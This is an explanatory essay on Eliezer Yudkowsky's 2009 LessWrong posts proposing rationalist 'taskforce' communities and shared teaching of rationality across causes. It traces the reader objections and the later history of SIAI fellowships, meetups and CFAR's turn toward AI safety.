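# Yudkowsky's "Church vs. Taskforce" and "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes": a rationalist community as a source of people for AI safety

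## What led Yudkowsky to write the posts, and what is a "taskforce"?

"Church vs. Taskforce" and "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" are short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He published them on 28 and 29 March 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking that he had founded a few weeks earlier. The first proposes that people without a religion form local communities around useful work. The second proposes that causes which depend on clear thinking share the work of teaching it, even though each would lose some of its pupils to the others. The essays are part of the history of AI safety because Yudkowsky's own cause was reducing the danger from advanced AI, and he had come to think that it needed more people who reasoned well.

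Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It was a small nonprofit, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2009 its main concern was existential risk from AI, the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Yudkowsky feared that people would build a machine far more capable than themselves, specify its goals badly, and get no second attempt. Few academics took the idea seriously at the time, and the institute relied on donations.

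To follow the case for this worry, a listener has to reason about an event without precedent and keep film plots from influencing the estimate. Yudkowsky thought that common errors of reasoning got in the way. Later in 2009 he gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at the Singularity Summit in New York, and The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, covered the talk. One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more plausible when it has more details, although every added detail makes it less probable. The journal's correspondent called the example ridiculous, arguing that "plausible" and "probable" mean different things.

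In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that many causes gain from the spread of rationality because people need a little more of it than usual to see the case for them. He considered the Singularity Institute an extreme example. After "years of bogging down", he threw up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, which here means that he turned from the original task to one that had to come before it. From late 2006 he had written about bias and reasoning on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong continued that work and let readers publish too.

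According to the encyclopedia article *Rationalist community*, this circle distinguishes epistemic rationality, which means forming true beliefs about the world, from instrumental rationality, which means acting to achieve one's goals. Yudkowsky treated both as skills that people could learn. A rationalist here is someone who tries to practise these skills and identifies with the community around LessWrong. This use of the word is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes, who held that reason comes before experience as a source of knowledge.

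### The series around the two posts

Both essays belong to "The Craft and the Community", a series of 31 posts from March and April 2009 that ended Yudkowsky's long run of essays on rationality. In his summary of the series, *The Craft and the Community* (2009), he called it a list of action items and warnings for anyone who might later try to build a rationalist community.

The opening post, "Raising the Sanity Waterline", introduced the image behind the plan, a "sanity waterline" that stands for the general level of clear thinking in a population. Yudkowsky compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird doesn't remove the gas. He asked what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise the waterline until religion went under.

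"Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" is about the people Yudkowsky expected to do the teaching: atheists, programmers and science-fiction fans, whom he considered stunningly bad at group projects. They voiced every disagreement but kept quiet when they agreed. When he once ran an online fundraising appeal, people who objected posted their reasons to the mailing lists, while donors gave without saying anything, so each donor seemed to be the only one.

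"Your Price for Joining" concerned how much people expect a group to change to suit them before they will join it. Yudkowsky thought that human instincts suit bands of about 40 people who participate equally, and that nonconformists therefore ask too much of larger groups. He likened them to 50 players dividing a pot of money who each demand 20 per cent, which adds up to ten times the pot.

The post *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?* (2009) leads directly to the taskforce idea. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wanted food and shelter for the victims of a tidal wave would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Richard Dawkins, the biologist and critic of religion, to mobilise atheists. He suspected this was because Catholics meet in person every week, among neighbours who share their cause, while LessWrong's readers were scattered across the world. If the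 reason was instead fear of hell, rationalists could do little about it. But he bet that if LessWrong's readers all lived within five miles of each other, they would get a lot more done from sheer motivation. He therefore thought the largest step they could take was to hold regular meetings of people who contribute to the same task. He had no data for any of this and presented it as a suspicion.

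### From church to taskforce

In *Church vs. Taskforce* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines that if religion vanished overnight, the largest gap would be the loss of church community, rather than of morals or ideals. He guessed that quite a lot of people who no longer really believe in God stay religious to keep their neighbours, friends and family, and would give up religion if everyone around them did too. He admitted that he did not understand church life well, and that the first benefits that came to mind were "brownies and babysitting". He preferred to use the hunter-gatherer band as his standard, asking what it gives its members and how much of that is missing from modern life.

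Some people already get community from work rather than church. In a friendly office, colleagues bake for each other, hire each other's teenagers as babysitters and perhaps help in a catastrophe. But an office exists to make money and a church exists for worship, so community is a by-product of both.

Yudkowsky then asked what someone building a community for its own sake would change about church. He doubted the early start on Sunday, the formal clothes (especially for children) and the weekly sermon by the same person on the same theme. He thought church buildings were very expensive and far too numerous. Several communities could share one hall at different times of the weekend, with a large screen for lectures and films instead of stained glass. Groups would compete to welcome people who had just moved to town, because that is when people most lack company and groups can most easily grow.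 He was unsure whether a formal rainy-day fund would improve on the casual help that church members give each other or spoil the relationship, and he wondered whether a group should instead require its members to keep up their own insurance. He said all of these ideas needed experiments.

A group designed this way still needs a reason to exist. Yudkowsky allowed that community might be reason enough, but noted that even hunter-gatherers shared the purpose of surviving and eating. Anything people have in common tends to draw them together, especially a goal, so he proposed choosing goals that are worth achieving in themselves. He called the result a taskforce, a local community held together by useful work, or in his words "all the work that needs doing to fix up this world".

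Most interests have too few followers in any one place to form a group, and Yudkowsky considered the internet of 2009 no substitute for meeting in person. He proposed that a community form around the most specific interest that can support a decent-sized group in its area. In a large enough city, 50 Linux programmers could form a group. Where there are too few of them, the group might be 15 people who write any kind of open-source software, and in the early days it might be 15 rationalists, each trying to improve the world in some way.

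The rule gives up some common purpose to get more members, and its last step gives up most of it. Fifteen open-source programmers can work on one program, but fifteen rationalists who improve the world in what Yudkowsky called "their assorted ways" may share only a way of thinking, which makes them more like a congregation than a work crew. In 2009 nearly every possible group was of this kind. Yudkowsky seems to have known how far off the rest was. "Is all of this just a dream? Maybe. Probably," he wrote, adding only that a start was possible in a city with enough rationalists who had heard of the idea. He did not mention AI in the essay, though he twice made the plan conditional on the Earth lasting long enough.

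### Objections in the comments

One reader disputed the premise that churches provide community by accident. The reader argued that a church's official purpose reveals little about what centuries of practice have shaped it to do, and that the features Yudkowsky wanted to drop looked like powerful rituals. This argument has some merit. A fixed hour every week saves everyone from negotiating a date, and a weekend morning comes before people have started on anything else. The reader added that communities are "slow and expensive experimental subjects", which makes Yudkowsky's promise to test everything harder to keep than it sounds.

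The EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry lists Scott Alexander beside Yudkowsky as a main influence on the movement. Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, asked how a taskforce would differ from a cross between a service club, such as the Lions or Kiwanis, and the local atheist society. Members of these service clubs meet socially and raise money for good works. Alexander granted that rationalists might choose better charities, but he doubted there were enough altruistic rationalists to need their own club. Someone replied that nobody mentions service clubs alongside religion. Another reader, who had been to some Rotary meetings, remembered a meal, a list of activities and the recognition of visitors, and asked what was special about the way a rationalist helps people.

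This objection shows that the idea wasn't new, but it also makes the idea look more feasible, because other readers kept supplying examples of secular groups that had lasted. Fraternal orders such as the Elks and the Odd Fellows had combined a social club with a primitive form of insurance, the mixture Yudkowsky was unsure about. The best example was the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of Californian hobbyists in the 1970s. One commenter called it pretty much the kind of community Yudkowsky had described and credited it with a large effect on the development of computers. Its members shared a narrow interest, had things to build, and lived near each other. The club therefore supports the upper end of Yudkowsky's rule, but it is weak evidence that a group of 15 rationalists with assorted projects would work.

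Alexander's doubt about numbers also touched on a weak point in the argument. A commenter called cousin_it complained that Yudkowsky had been conflating "rationalist" with "altruist". Phil Goetz, another regular, agreed that thinking clearly doesn't oblige anyone to improve the world. Yudkowsky replied that Goetz had misread him, but didn't say how. Another commenter read Yudkowsky more charitably, as saying that most people are somewhat altruistic but bad at it, so many rationalists will be altruistic too and will want to do better. That is enough for the proposal to make sense, but it doesn't settle how many rationalists would turn up to work.

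Brad Taylor raised a more technical objection from the economics of religion. Churches build community partly by making membership burdensome, often through demands that look crazy from outside, and rationalists seem unlikely to put up with those. The theory goes back to the economist Laurence Iannaccone's 1992 paper "Sacrifice and Stigma", and TaxProf Blog's *the economics of religion* (2026) explains it plainly. A congregation produces goods that all its members enjoy, such as help in hard times. If people can get those goods with little effort, they have an incentive to take them and contribute nothing, and the help disappears. Demanding rules deter these free riders. Keeping the Sabbath, for example, is a much greater burden for someone who came for the babysitting than for someone who wanted to spend the day with the congregation anyway. Survey results that Iannaccone published in 1994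 fit the theory, with members of stricter denominations more committed and less involved in secular organisations.

One reader answered Taylor that in a religious society public atheism is itself a costly signal. Another pointed out that it shows only a break with religion and doesn't commit anyone to a particular club, which seems right. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter who signed as Rob argued that telling people God wants them to act for the group works, but that rational people cannot imitate it because an honest account of the costs may put people off.

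Still, the theory is less damaging to the taskforce than it first appears. In *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, McBride (2014) argued that a church which wants to survive has to let some people take without giving for a while. If people contribute more the longer they have been exposed to a religion, then tolerating a newcomer's free ride is a risky but necessary investment. Yudkowsky's plan to court people who have just moved to town is the same kind of investment. A requirement that deters free riders can also do something useful. In *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?* Yudkowsky had suggested a group norm of giving at least 5 per cent of income to real causes, half the usual religious tithe. Someone who wants only the company will dislike that about as much as a dietary law. Taylor's objection does rule out a group that asks nothing of its regulars.

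A reader in Rio de Janeiro worried that groups founded for a purpose later begin to serve themselves. A pastor had once told this reader about a coast with many shipwrecks, where volunteers founded a rescue association. It grew and began to hold parties. One night a ship sank during a party, and other volunteers went out to it and founded a new association. The same thing happened to that one, and eventually there were about five. The reader did not know whether the story was true but had seen the same drift in every church they had belonged to. *Are you building a community or a club?*, an opinion piece on the site Opensource.com, contains the same complaint about clubs in general. Both are only personal impressions, and in the pastor's story somebody still rescues the sailors each time an association drifts.

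Yudkowsky gave stronger grounds for the worry a few posts later in the series. "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" argues that donors who try to buy warm feelings, status and actual good with the same money get a mediocre amount of each, and should buy them separately. "Money: The Unit of Caring" argues that unskilled volunteering wastes the gains from specialisation, and that people help far more by giving professional work or the money they earn from it. A taskforce is an attempt to get friendship and useful work from the same evenings, mostly from volunteers. His best defence is that meeting may motivate people, so that they do more in total than people who donate alone, even if meetings are an inefficient way to work. In March 2009 nobody had tested this on rationalists.

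The sharpest exchange was about evangelism. One commenter wrote that belief systems that aim to spread themselves tend to turn "really icky over time", whereas scientists and painters have other goals, and science spread because it works. The commenter compared preaching to pushy selling of an inferior product and added, "Right now you (we) have no product, and preaching is no substitute." Someone replied that giving up evangelism hands victory to those who keep doing it, and that one should study its dangers and try to avoid them. The critic expanded the comment into a post, "The Benefits of Rationality?", which appeared on 31 March and asked for successes that outsiders could verify. Readers cited wearing seat belts in taxis, better job performance and larger donations, but all of these were self-reported.

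In April 2009, Alexander argued in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* that the extra techniques taught on LessWrong were less valuable than its readers supposed. He distinguished them from the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person, which everyone agreed was beneficial. Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this. He wrote in the same series that self-proclaimed rationalists did not seem to get much personal benefit from their craft, and he compared their training unfavourably with a first-dan black belt's training in hitting people. He also warned that a school that cannot test its methods ends up rewarding whoever founds the next school.

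This is the most damaging objection, though it damages the project of creating rationalists more than the taskforce. A group that builds shelters or writes software can show people what it has made, whatever its members believe about probability, but a group that mainly creates more rationalists has only those rationalists to show. By late April Yudkowsky thought the series had pushed readers the wrong way, towards conversation about conversation, and had made present accomplishments seem small compared with grander dreams. He said so in a post called "Less Meta", where he proposed a return to practical advice.

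## Why should competing causes share the work of making people more rational?

A small charity that teaches people to reason well pays for all of the teaching, and many of its pupils then go on to support something else. It might do better to ask for money directly. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky proposed that causes in this position share the teaching and put up with the losses. His argument runs as follows:

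1. Some causes need people to think a little more clearly than usual before they see the case, even as sympathetic bystanders.
2. The same general teaching material can serve all of these causes.
3. No cause keeps every supporter it creates, because some of its pupils will prefer another cause.
4. Each cause also gains some of the people whom the others have taught.
5. Each cause therefore does better if all of them teach than if each recruits only for itself.

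Yudkowsky's examples were atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, which have little to do with each other. Both would benefit if people learned to face an uncomfortable truth that spoils "a fine righteous tirade", so an atheist who teaches that habit also helps the campaign for legalisation. One reader asked why anyone should count drug legalisation as a good cause. The question matters because nearly all campaigners believe that clear thinkers would agree with them, and some of those campaigners are wrong. If the teaching works, a cause with a bad case will lose supporters.

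Robin Hanson had recommended the same training for a different reason. According to Econlib's summary of one of his talks, people who disagree with your cause are usually more right than you think, so you should work on your own biases before you commit to it. Hanson wanted people to check whether their cause deserved support, whereas Yudkowsky had already chosen his and wanted more people who could understand why he had chosen it.

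The 2009 text refers to the Singularity Institute only as "The Institute Which May Not Be Named", while the later book version of *Rationality* names it as MIRI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* explains that Yudkowsky had banned two topics from the new site until the end of April 2009. These were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and the singularity, the upheaval that some people expect such AI to bring. The ban meant that Yudkowsky was following his own advice about keeping quiet, though the joking name can't have hidden much from regular readers.

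### Where clear thinking matters most

Some causes depend on careful reasoning much more than others. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), gave a reason in her 2010 LessWrong post *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help*. In sculpture, cooking or selling, people find out quickly and easily whether they are doing well, so they can try things, copy whoever is best and keep what works. They hardly need to reason. Nobody can learn by trial and error how to influence the long-term future, or whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of later revival. People have only their reasoning to go on for such questions, so Salamon thought they should train it.

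Salamon's example was a man she called Jim, who wanted to "help shape the singularity" and had blocked LessWrong on his computer because it distracted him. He planned to promote free markets in the United States. He hoped that this would spread free markets to poor countries, that growth and education would follow, and that more people would then work towards a good future. Salamon objected that the plan would work only if every step did. A commenter counted eight steps and calculated that, at 80 per cent confidence in each, the plan had about a 17 per cent chance of success. Another pointed out that a long argument can still be more likely to be true than a short, bad one.

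Programmers in the comments disputed one of Salamon's examples. She had listed programming among the tasks with quick feedback, but a programmer may not find out for years whether other people can maintain the code or an intruder can abuse it. Feedback is therefore a matter of degree, though her main point stands. Another reader raised a more serious objection. They asked how an outsider could tell that the people on LessWrong reasoned unusually well, and thought most people should rely on data and expert judgement. Someone replied that, in their experience, a fairly small amount of study improved many people's thinking. That is only an impression, and better evidence is hard to get for the reason Salamon gave. When nobody can check the answers to a question, those answers can't be used to test whether the teaching worked.

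Salamon's argument supports Yudkowsky's first premise, but it also suggests that some causes will benefit more than others. Campaigners for legalisation can compare places with different drug laws, but people worried about advanced AI have no earlier case to point to, so they have more to gain from a public that can follow an abstract argument. Jim's case also shows how hard it is to teach reasoning without steering people between causes, since he arrived with his own plan and a rationalist began by finding fault with it.

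Hanson later questioned whether general teaching can serve every cause. In *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014), Scott Alexander quotes and disagrees with a post in which Hanson told readers not to present themselves as rationalists in general, because each person has "a very limited budget of rationality" to allocate. If Hanson is right, a person may reason carefully about God and carelessly about drugs, and lessons that atheists pay for will do little for anyone else. Yudkowsky's plan depends on the skill carrying over from one subject to another, and he offered no evidence that it does.

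### What Yudkowsky asked of each cause

Organisers who join the common effort must be able to stop talking about their own cause while they teach, "even though it is the best cause ever". They should stop seeing other causes as rivals for a fixed number of rationalists, and keep arguments about priorities to forums set aside for them. One reader replied sarcastically that opponents of religion should then keep quiet for the benefit of Christians who accept evolution. Another explained that the request applied only to the shared space, much as many hobby forums ban politics. The first reader accepted this but rejected silence that served only to preserve harmony.

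Yudkowsky also wanted causes to describe themselves more modestly. He recalled that the incoming president of "a certain organization" had compared its message with that of the X-Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for feats of technology. The organisation had little luck telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could do, while the foundation had tremendous success telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. The president was probably Michael Vassar, whom GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) names as president of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky thought that calling a cause "best" motivates people hardly more than calling it "cool" but requires much more proof. It also invites comparison with every other good cause, which may spoil people's satisfaction with what they have already given.

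The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argues that listeners may turn against the whole cause, as well as the speaker, when a known advocate of reducing existential risk says something they find unbelievable. The claim to be the most important charity in the world is easy to disbelieve, so this argument supports Yudkowsky's advice. The post's account of how listeners react is plausible, but it includes no measurements.

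Yudkowsky's tolerance for other causes had limits. In 2009 he wrote that someone who finds homes for stray puppies is probably exploiting bugs in human psychology for personal gain. Several readers objected, and one argued that compassion for all living things is not a bug. The book version instead uses teaching salsa dance as the project outside the common effort, which makes the point without accusing anyone. But the puppy example raises a difficulty for the modest message. One commenter did not think rescuing dogs was especially important but might join such a project for fun. If causes recruit by being cool, dog rescue will do very well, and the only way to keep it out is to judge which causes matter more, an argument Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of the shared space.

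A commenter gave a better reason for sharing the work than any in the essay. Many charities would gain if people overcame scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many. No single charity wants to correct the public on this, because it would seem cold for discussing human lives in terms of cost-effectiveness. A separate teaching organization could take that risk for all of them.

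### An illustration with five causes

Yudkowsky saw that causes might benefit from the common effort without contributing to it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the organisers of five causes each choose between two ways of recruiting. A direct appeal brings in 30 supporters, all for the organisers' own cause. Teaching rationality creates 75 supporters, split equally so that each cause gets 15.

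| What the organisers do | Each cause that teaches gets | Each cause that appeals directly gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five appeal directly | – | 30 |
| All five teach | 75 | – |
| Four teach and one appeals directly | 60 | 90 |
| The same, but the four shut the fifth out | 60 | 30 |

When everyone teaches, each cause receives 15 supporters from each of the five teachers, or 75 in all. If one organiser switches to a direct appeal, its cause gets 30 from the appeal and still receives 60 from the other four, for a total of 90. Switching gains a cause 15 supporters whatever the others do, but if all five switch, each gets only 30, less than half the 75 they would have had by teaching. This is a commons problem, in which each party gains by taking from a shared resource without contributing, so the resource runs short.

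Yudkowsky proposed that the shared teaching materials stop mentioning the project of any group that won't share its rationalists or tell them about other projects. In the example, a defector that is completely excluded loses the 60 supporters it would have drawn from the other four groups and is left with 30. Some people will still find the project, but exclusion only has to keep away more than 15 of the 60 to leave the defector worse off than if it had cooperated.

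The result depends on pupils splitting equally among the causes. Suppose instead that one cause attracts 55 of every 75 people taught, and the other four attract 5 each. When all five teach, the popular cause gets 275 supporters and each small cause gets 25. A small cause would get 30 by going alone, so the threat of exclusion would no longer keep it teaching. To do as well by staying, it needs to attract at least 6 of every 75 pupils, or 8 per cent. The popular cause would get 55 even if it were the only one teaching, so it has reason to carry on after the others leave. It could also persuade the small causes to stay by giving each one help worth slightly more than five supporters. Yudkowsky did not discuss help of this kind. He thought the commons problem "doesn't seem too hard to deal with", which is too optimistic unless pupils spread themselves fairly evenly.

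The causes would probably not gain equal numbers of people, because those who learn to compare causes by their results will often reach similar conclusions, especially if they learned from the same teachers. Whoever runs the shared materials also decides which groups count as defectors and which projects are worthy. In 2009 the obvious person to run them was Yudkowsky, who had his own cause, AI safety.

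### Do causes compete for the same generosity?

The argument so far treats supporters as people whom one cause wins and another loses, which Yudkowsky thought was partly a mistake. He assumed that most potential supporters are altruistic akrasics, people who wish they could bring themselves to do more good, so arguing over which cause is best might reduce the total good they do. He answered the objection that a dollar given to one charity cannot go to another by arguing that people don't treat their money as a single sum. Their dollars come out of different mental accounts, and giving them takes different amounts of willpower, which he called the true limiting resource. People also like to spread their donations in case one cause fails, and hearing about another cause may increase the total they are willing to give.

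He cited no research for any of this. A grateful reader who called the idea a practical breakthrough asked for links to some.

Mental accounts have the best support. The economist Richard Thaler described them in the 1980s, and they are a standard part of behavioural economics. The idea that willpower is a limited supply has weaker support. In 2009 many researchers believed that one act of self-control leaves a person with less for the next, but in 2016 Hagger and colleagues published a test of that effect in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found it was close to zero. Yudkowsky's argument can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker claim that giving is more painful in some circumstances than in others.

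In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), the economists Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx used American tax data on donations after deadly tornadoes to test whether giving to one cause takes money from another. Households well away from a tornado's path gave more, and charities in their own areas did not lose income. This is good evidence that a new appeal can increase total giving. But a campaign about a future risk lacks a tornado's sudden news and visible victims, so the result may not extend to the causes Yudkowsky had in mind.

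An earlier experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to increase giving by teaching people to reason. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that a single identified victim attracts more sympathy than a large number of victims. People then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the many. A commenter on a later copy of *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* cited this work as showing that people who think analytically about charity give less to everyone, which is a broader claim than the finding supports. One short lesson is not an education in rationality, but the plan needs teaching to increase total giving, and this lesson reduced it.

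Even if several appeals for money raise more in total than one would, the same may not be true of appeals for people. A donor can give to five charities in a year, but hardly anyone can have five careers. Causes that look for researchers and staff, as AI safety does, therefore compete much more directly than charities that ask for money by post.

### Tolerance or ranking?

Two days after the essay on common interest, Yudkowsky published *Money: The Unit of Caring*, which seems to conflict with it. It begins with a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A roughly rational agent should gain nothing by moving a unit of resources from one task to another, because it would already have made any move that brought a gain. Everything worth doing therefore has a value in one common currency, which Yudkowsky called expected utilons, or units of expected good. Society's version of that currency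 is money. If you would spend $5 on a burrito but not on some cause, you care less about the cause than about the burrito. This reasoning rules out keeping separate mental accounts for different uses of money.

A day later, *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* advised a new billionaire on how to divide donations. To get a warm feeling, the billionaire should anonymously give $10,000 to a struggling student. To get status, they should give $100,000 to the most fashionable X-Prize and boast about it. The rest should go to whichever charity offers the most expected utilons per dollar, until its returns fall below those of the next on the list. Yudkowsky suggested spending at least 20 times as much on utilons as on warm feelings. He also said that money for an X-Prize should not be counted as altruism, three days after he had held up the X-Prize as a model of how to appeal to donors.

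The essays are compatible if one is about how to speak to people and the others are about how to decide. People keep mental accounts, so a fundraiser has to work with them, while a donor who knows about them can try to do better. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since he would send anyone "cold-blooded enough" to maximise expected good to a forum where causes compete for first place. Brian Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, wrote that utilitarians ought in theory to give wherever the expected value is highest, but that doing so with every cent may be too much to ask of human beings.

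But a school that succeeds will produce more of these cold-blooded donors. If they follow the advice to the billionaire, most of their money will go to the top of a list, and causes lower down can share only what is left.

Effective altruism, a movement that compares ways of doing good by evidence and argument, took the list as its starting point. One commenter nevertheless called it a "stellar" implementation of Yudkowsky's idea, and it does unite supporters of many causes around a common method. But its members rank causes in public, which he wanted to confine to specialised forums. Their best argument for ranking is that causes differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar. Suppose one charity does 100 times as much good per dollar as another, and a friendlier message persuades donors to give equally to both. Donors must then give almost twice as much in total to do as much good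 as they would by giving only to the better charity.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that a ranking does no good if it discourages people from giving anything. He also expected the gaps between causes to close, because money would go to the neglected ones until it was no longer clear which was best. But someone must first find the neglected causes, which takes a ranking of some kind.

In 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell reported that several people had asked what a donation to the Singularity Institute was worth. Two years later one of GiveWell's directors, Holden Karnofsky, answered at length on LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained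 in writing. Karnofsky counted the admission in the institute's favour. The institute's supporters probably would not have got such an admission if everyone had politely praised the project.

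## How was the plan carried out, and did it stay open to many causes?

In the summer of 2009, a few months after the two essays appeared, the Singularity Institute brought 15 LessWrong readers together in a house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects that might reduce existential risk. That December Anna Salamon, then on the institute's staff, announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) that people could join the programme at any time of year. Fellows would do research on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", help with a website about forecasting the future, and think about what to do with their lives. The programme cost about $1,000 per fellow per month, including flights.

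The fellowship was very close to a taskforce, since the fellows lived together and had a common purpose and work to do. It served only one cause, but Yudkowsky had asked for the shared teaching to be neutral, not each cause's own projects. The institute's recruiting on LessWrong was more awkward, because the site was the shared space. Another charity could have posted its own call there, but it would have been appealing to people who had come to read the institute's co-founder.

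One commenter on the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* asked why an institute that wanted to build a safe AI was recruiting from LessWrong, an amateur forum, rather than from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky replied that he was looking for rarer talent, such as people who had competed in mathematics olympiads. In his essay, he had instead wanted a large number of people to reason a little better than usual. A forum full of abstract argument may attract olympiad contestants, but it can't turn ordinary readers into them, so its use here is more in selecting people than in teaching them. When the institute advertised a later round, a reader asked whether it wanted to turn ordinary LessWrong readers into awesome people or awesome people into super-awesome ones, and pointed out that these would be two different programmes.

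### Local groups without a common task

LessWrong readers also began to meet in their own cities, as Yudkowsky had hoped. The best-known early group was in New York. In March 2011 one of its members published a case study on LessWrong, describing people who met every week and had become close friends. That December another member, Raymond Arnold, held a winter solstice celebration for the group, with songs and readings. The group therefore had the companionship and ritual of a church, but its members had no common project.

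*Details of Taskforces; or, Cooperate Now* tried to supply one. It proposed finding people nearby who were asking how to do the most good in the world, and holding regular gatherings to answer that question and act on the answer. In the comments, someone who had belonged to a close group of similar people said that it had changed all of their lives, and that the advantages of being alike more than made up for a small gap in knowledge. The author thought that differences help when people are still working out what to do. Both may be right, because a group needs a range of views to choose a task and a good deal of agreement to carry it out. The proposed group would still have had to choose its task.

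Another LessWrong reader later explained why moving on to a definite task was so hard. The reader was happy to have found such wonderful people, and specialising would mean choosing a topic that bored most of them, so the group had to stay general to keep everyone interested. Yudkowsky had treated the general group as an early stage, and had not considered that its members might like each other too much to split up.

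### What CFAR taught

Salamon helped to start CFAR in 2012 at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and it is the best test of whether a school of rationality could serve many causes. Her colleagues Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith joined intending to build an organisation that favoured no cause. From 2012 to 2020 CFAR ran about 60 retreats of four days or more. A standard workshop cost $3,900.

Many of the classes taught simple routines. A trigger-action plan ties an intended action to a specific cue. For example, someone who wants more exercise might resolve to take the stairs whenever they see the lift doors. In the inner simulator class, people imagined that a plan had failed and noticed whether they felt surprised. If they didn't, the plan needed more work. Goal factoring means listing everything you get from an activity and looking for a better way to get each thing. In double crux, two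 people who disagree look for a narrower question on which their disagreement depends, so that each would change their mind if the answer went the other way.

None of this concerns AI, and someone campaigning to legalise marijuana could use all of it. But CFAR was less neutral in choosing people than in choosing lessons. Salamon (2025) recalled in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she had been scared about AI risk all the time. The guests she thought most worth inviting back were mainly those who might do good work on AI safety, along with likely donors and people who would spread the culture. She wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way.

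A common school that gets most of its donations from one cause resembles the lopsided version of the five-cause example. This reliance also meant that the donors were paying for recruits, so they would have considered a workshop a failure if all its graduates went into animal welfare.

### The change of focus in 2016

In December 2016 CFAR made its priority official when Salamon (2016) announced, in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, that it would try to improve thinking among the fairly small number of people working on existential risk. She had in mind AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

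She argued that the quality of people's thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did. Making an AI safe is a research problem, and, in her words, "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." Persuading people to repeat CFAR's views would therefore achieve little, but helping them find and correct their own mistakes might achieve a lot. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how accurate someone's predictions are (lower is better).

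Like Yudkowsky, Salamon thought that people need unusual clarity to deal with AI risk, and that one should teach them to think before telling them what to think. But she gave up the idea of teaching everyone, writing that CFAR was too small to pursue every use of rationality evenly.

Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), Salamon set out which parts of neutrality she meant to keep. Staff would give students all the information they would want, even if CFAR thought some of it misleading. They would also introduce students to skilled thinkers of any opinion, and do nothing that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it. A commenter illustrated the first promise with the example of a social democrat who is asked about government policy by a libertarian. She will be tempted to give him only the evidence for her own side, but the commenter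 thought she should tell him everything relevant that she knows.

The last promise is the most demanding, and it is a good standard for any teacher who has a cause. Salamon admitted that she had "goofed", most notably with Galef and Smith, who had joined expecting a neutral organisation and did not get one. She blamed poor planning, not deceit. She was still struggling to describe the new arrangement. In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) offered a one-sentence description of the change for discussion. Salamon suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" instead, insisted that the two descriptions did not mean the same thing, and asked for help wording hers clearly. A reader of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* found it extremely heavy with jargon.

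### What critics thought CFAR would lose

Some of the critics were themselves worried about AI, but they wanted CFAR to stay neutral because an explicit focus on AI might put off people who would otherwise come. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be while sharing its office and some of its staff.

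A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011, made a deeper objection. The methods of rationality were young and still changing, and if the people developing them all worked and socialised with others who put AI first, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods that supported putting AI first. The lawyer also thought it unusually hard to tell whether work on AI risk was succeeding, because only experts could judge its progress and CFAR proposed to train those experts. With global warming, by comparison, anyone can look up the average temperature of the planet.

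Salamon's own point from 2010 about scarce feedback strengthens this objection, because a school learns whether its lessons work from pupils who get feedback themselves, such as someone running a business. Another commenter made a similar point, writing that CFAR could make a fortune teaching software companies if it could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take.

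The lawyer did not object to some courses for AI researchers, and guessed that they already took up about half of CFAR's effort. Going further might mean running four courses a quarter for researchers, instead of two for researchers and two for the public. The lawyer expected the gain from this to be smaller than the loss of ideas from people with other interests. Salamon did not plan to go that far. She told another reader that the public workshops would continue, probably with a similar amount of development work, because she valued an independent community and CFAR still needed the fees.

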